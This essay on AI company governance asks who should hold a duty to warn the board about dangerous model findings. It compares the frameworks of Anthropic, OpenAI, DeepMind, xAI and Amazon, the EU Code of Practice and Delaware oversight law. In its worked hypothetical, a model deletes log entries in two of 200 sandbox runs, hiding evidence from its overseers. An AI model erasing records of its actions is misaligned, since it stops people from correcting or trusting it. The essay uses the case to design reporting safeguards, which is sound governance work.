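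Anthropic lists six duties for its Responsible Scaling Officer, including approving releases, securing enough resources for the policy and handling complaints that somebody has broken it. Warning the board is not among them. The board and the trust do receive other staff's comments on each Risk Report, so a critic's objection reaches the directors even if the executives rejected it, though normally after the decision.

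Anthropic's rule on breaches comes closest to a duty to warn. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A tester who found something dangerous that broke no rule couldn't use this route. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history.

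OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to tell the leadership about "any applicable risks" along with its recommendation. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable for routine advice, but it discourages the group from asking for disruptive action, which is the request that matters most in an emergency.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, gives the board's Safety and Security Committee oversight of safety practices across all of OpenAI. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano is a member. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to show the committee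 only material changes to the framework. When an incident occurs, staff must notify "appropriate internal teams".

OpenAI also reorganised the people who supply the evidence. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company put safety and research under one new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

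The two accounts of the Preparedness team may describe much the same arrangement. The July change matters more for a duty to warn, because the head of safety now presumably reports to someone who is also responsible for research. The formal route from the advisory group to the chief executive did not change, pending the promised revision of the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that could review the company's decisions: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version replaced them with an unnamed "governance function". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to hear about a danger.

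xAI weakened a promise that resembled a duty to warn. In February 2025 it undertook to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, and by August it had changed this to "may notify".

Amazon's rule is the clearest of the twelve because it specifies who must report, when and to whom. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the team that tested it must report this to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The rule doesn't require the team to ask for anything, and one of the recipients runs the group that built the model.

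### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

Directors can have the power to stop a chief executive and still depend on that person for information. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

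Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge whether those processes worked.

The journalist Keach Hagey later reported two examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

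Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the old board's actions were not motivated by concern about product safety. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

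The model's age is a fair explanation for why nobody thought the launch needed the board's attention. But WilmerHale's finding concerns the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman and doesn't settle whether he had misinformed them about safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

If Hagey's account is right, the board learned about the test in India by luck. The directors had just spent six hours in a meeting, and the employee who told them had no duty to do so.

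### What US law expects of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where company law already requires directors to do more than rely on chance conversations to learn about serious risks. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, and must then pay attention to the information they receive.

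In 2019 the state's supreme court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive listeria tests over several years, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report these results to it. The court therefore allowed a shareholder to sue the directors. Model safety is probably as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell.

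In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that officers have a similar duty and must report serious warning signs in their own area to those above them. A head of safety who is an officer may therefore already have a weak duty to warn.

Directors' duty of oversight is weak because a shareholder has to prove bad faith. Directors who set up a poor reporting system will usually escape liability if they made a genuine attempt and didn't knowingly ignore what they heard. They also owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by a model couldn't sue for breach of it.

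### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores.

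OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% on reporting risks to senior management and the board. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, and xAI scored zero. Companies did worse on having people whose job is to challenge management, with none scoring above 50%.

| Company | People who challenge management | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | All risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
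| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Anthropic has a risk officer but no board risk committee, while OpenAI has the committee but no risk officer. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median score of 20%, so most of what a good system needs already exists somewhere in the industry.

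The scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. G42's framework came second on governance with 38%, but SaferAI, where the researchers work, helped write it. Although the researchers disclose this, it is a reason to treat that score with some caution.

A company can score well on reporting without requiring anyone to warn the board. Anthropic earned its 75% partly because its executives shared their decisions with the directors. Executives could share every decision for years without ever telling the board about a danger before they decided.

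### How the EU divides responsibility

The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies to give different people different parts of the job:

- Oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and carries out risk assessments.
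- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, checks whether the whole system is adequate and reports to the overseers.

Under the Code, the monitoring executive must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. This is the Code's most valuable condition, because it separates the person who looks for problems from the person whose project those problems would delay. Anthropic appointed its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. An officer who also leads research would not fit the Code's description of a monitor, and neither would OpenAI's vice-president for safety and research. Either company could still comply by giving the monitoring job to someone else, and the Code also allows other arrangements that achieve the same aim.

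OpenAI describes its division of responsibility mainly in terms of legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in Europe, where its directors oversee systemic risk. A regulator can see from this which company to fine, but a worried tester can't see which person to warn.

A company could follow the Code closely and still be slow to warn its board. The monitoring executive has to assess risks, but the Code sets no deadline for telling the board about a danger that hasn't yet caused a serious incident.

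### Eight candidates for the duty

The person with the duty to warn needs to see the evidence, be able to disagree with the executives, get an answer from them, and keep their job afterwards.

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Independence | Authority | Personal cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the system card | Mostly finished results, often late | Low | None over the release | High |
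| Evaluation lead | Best, including transcripts | Low | Can repeat tests, but seldom stop a release | High |
| Designated risk officer | Good, if staff must send results | Depends on who can dismiss the officer | Whatever the board grants | Moderate |
| Internal audit | Good, but usually after the event | Fairly high | Can demand records | Moderate |
| Chief executive | Whatever staff pass up | Low | Nearly complete | Low within the company, though the launch may suffer |
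| Board committee | Whatever managers send, unless it asks for more | Fairly high | Can reverse decisions | Low |
| External evaluator | Whatever the company allows | High, but future access is at stake | None | May lose access or work |
| Government institute | Whatever the company allows or the law requires | High | Depends on the country | Low |

The chief executive and the board committee are decision makers, so they should receive warnings. If the chief executive were the only person required to inform the board, it would recreate the problem Toner described. The committee can ask for reports, but it would first have to suspect something was wrong.

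An evaluation lead knows the evidence best but is badly placed to act on it, because he works with the people whose launch he would delay. He should have a duty to pass on certain findings without having to judge whether they justify confronting the chief executive. A system card writer has even less influence. David Robinson, who held that job at OpenAI, ended up publishing his main warning in a magazine.

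Internal auditors could usefully check, a few times a year, whether the right findings reached the right people. They would usually be too slow to give the warning themselves. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, so most would have to start from nothing.

Outsiders can be blunter, as Apollo was when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. But in 2025 none of the twelve companies promised in its framework not to interfere with what external evaluators wrote. Anthropic now lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish any concerns, including about the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

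*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger version of this role. Auditors would see internal records and interview staff, disclose their financial ties, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. They would give their full reports to a company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, so their findings could reach other decision makers even if the chief executive didn't want to hear them.

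Such auditors are still some way off. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the lowest to be the best that current practice achieves. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

A government institute is the most independent candidate, and its staff risk little by speaking. Britain's AI Security Institute studies models and can brief ministers, but it has no power to halt a release. It also tests a limited number of models for a limited time, so it would miss many of the problems that a company's staff see every day.

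The designated risk officer is the best choice, provided the post is independent. The board committee should appoint the officer, set the officer's pay and be the only body that can dismiss them. The officer shouldn't run research or products, and should be able to read any transcript or alert without asking the team that produced it.

Anthropic's officer also approves releases, and executives can't ignore someone whose signature they need. But an officer who has approved a model will find it harder to warn about it a month later, because doing so also means admitting a mistake. The power to order a short pause is better than the power to approve releases.

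The officer could delay a release for up to five working days while the committee decides. This would get the executives' attention, and the officer would have no earlier approval of their own to defend.

### One finding, two routes

The hypothetical sandbox finding can be used to compare the officer with the second-best choice, an external evaluator with a duty to report. In that example, a model due for release on the 17th had deleted log entries in two of 200 runs, and the evaluation lead left this out of his summary.

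Suppose first that the company has a risk officer and that deleting evidence is on a short list of findings staff must send straight to her. The tester sends both transcripts on the 3rd. On the 4th the officer learns from the engineers that the model is already running on servers with customer data. On the 5th she asks the chief executive to take it off those servers and delay the release.

He agrees to the first request and refuses the second. She pauses the release, and on the 6th she sends the committee her warning and his reply. The committee has until the 13th, four days before the planned launch, to back one of them. The officer doesn't depend on the evaluation lead's summary.

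Suppose the company has no such officer, but an external evaluator receives the model on the 3rd and has ten days to test it. If the model deletes logs in 1% of runs, she has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 runs, and an 87% chance in 200. She doesn't have to rely on luck if her contract lets her read the company's transcripts. She may still not find out about the customer servers, because she is testing only the model.

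She reports to managers on the 13th. If they do nothing, she goes to the board committee on the 14th, and if the committee doesn't reply within a working day, she tells a government institute. This resembles the auditor's route to the US securities regulator. The chief executive can't fire her because she works for a different organisation, but her warning reaches the board eight days later than the officer's, and the model has been handling customer data in the meantime.

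The officer is faster and knows more about the company, but an external evaluator is harder to silence. A company should therefore give the duty to the officer and let the evaluator inspect the officer's record of findings, warnings and replies. The evaluator could then check a sample of test transcripts for any that should have led to a warning.

### If one person has the duty, others may stay silent

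Colleagues may assume that a risk officer will deal with every danger. Warnings could also stop with the officer, as they did with NASA managers Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz before Challenger's last flight.

A hypothetical calculation shows when this objection succeeds. Twenty employees know about a danger, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the chief executive, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The company then appoints an officer who passes on 90% of the serious findings she hears about, and everyone else stops going to the chief executive. This makes a warning more likely only if she hears about more than 71% of those findings. If she hears about 60%, the chance of a warning falls to 54%.

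So the appointment could make things worse if the company did nothing else. The company can prevent this by requiring staff to pass listed findings to the officer, as nuclear firms must inform theirs, and by also letting anyone go directly to the board committee. Proctor's bystander effect is also a reason against leaving the duty with all twenty.

### If warnings are frequent, executives may ignore them

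Sherman Kent's complaint that analysts warn too much would apply to a nervous risk officer.

An officer can be right to warn even if no incident follows most of her warnings. Suppose a delay costs $30 million and would prevent an incident costing $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 3%. An officer who warns when the chance is 10% is therefore right to warn each time, even though she will see no incident nine times out of ten.

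Executives should judge the person who holds the duty to warn by the probabilities she gave. If she gives many warnings at 10%, about one in ten of the dangers should prove real. Executives will need patience, since there is a 35% chance that ten such warnings in a row will all be false alarms. She can protect her credibility by issuing warnings only when she wants someone to act, and putting lesser findings in a monthly list.

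### If silence is punishable, the officer may warn about everything

An officer who faces a fine for missing a danger but no penalty for a false alarm has a reason to report too much. This can happen in banking. US financial firms must report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that heavy fines for missed cases can lead banks to file so many reports that investigators can't pick out the important ones.

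The nuclear industry, by contrast, has too few reports, perhaps because reporting hurts the firm that does it. A bank loses little by reporting a customer, but a nuclear firm that reports a defect may have to pay for repairs and explain itself to its regulator. A risk officer who asks her own chief executive to delay a launch is in a position much more like the nuclear firm's, so too few warnings are probably a greater danger than too many.

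The law could punish a risk officer who knowingly withheld a listed finding from the board, and protect one who read the evidence, judged it harmless and recorded her reasons. She would then gain nothing by forwarding every odd result. The same penalty should apply to an executive who knowingly kept the finding from her, because otherwise the company could protect itself by keeping its risk officer uninformed.
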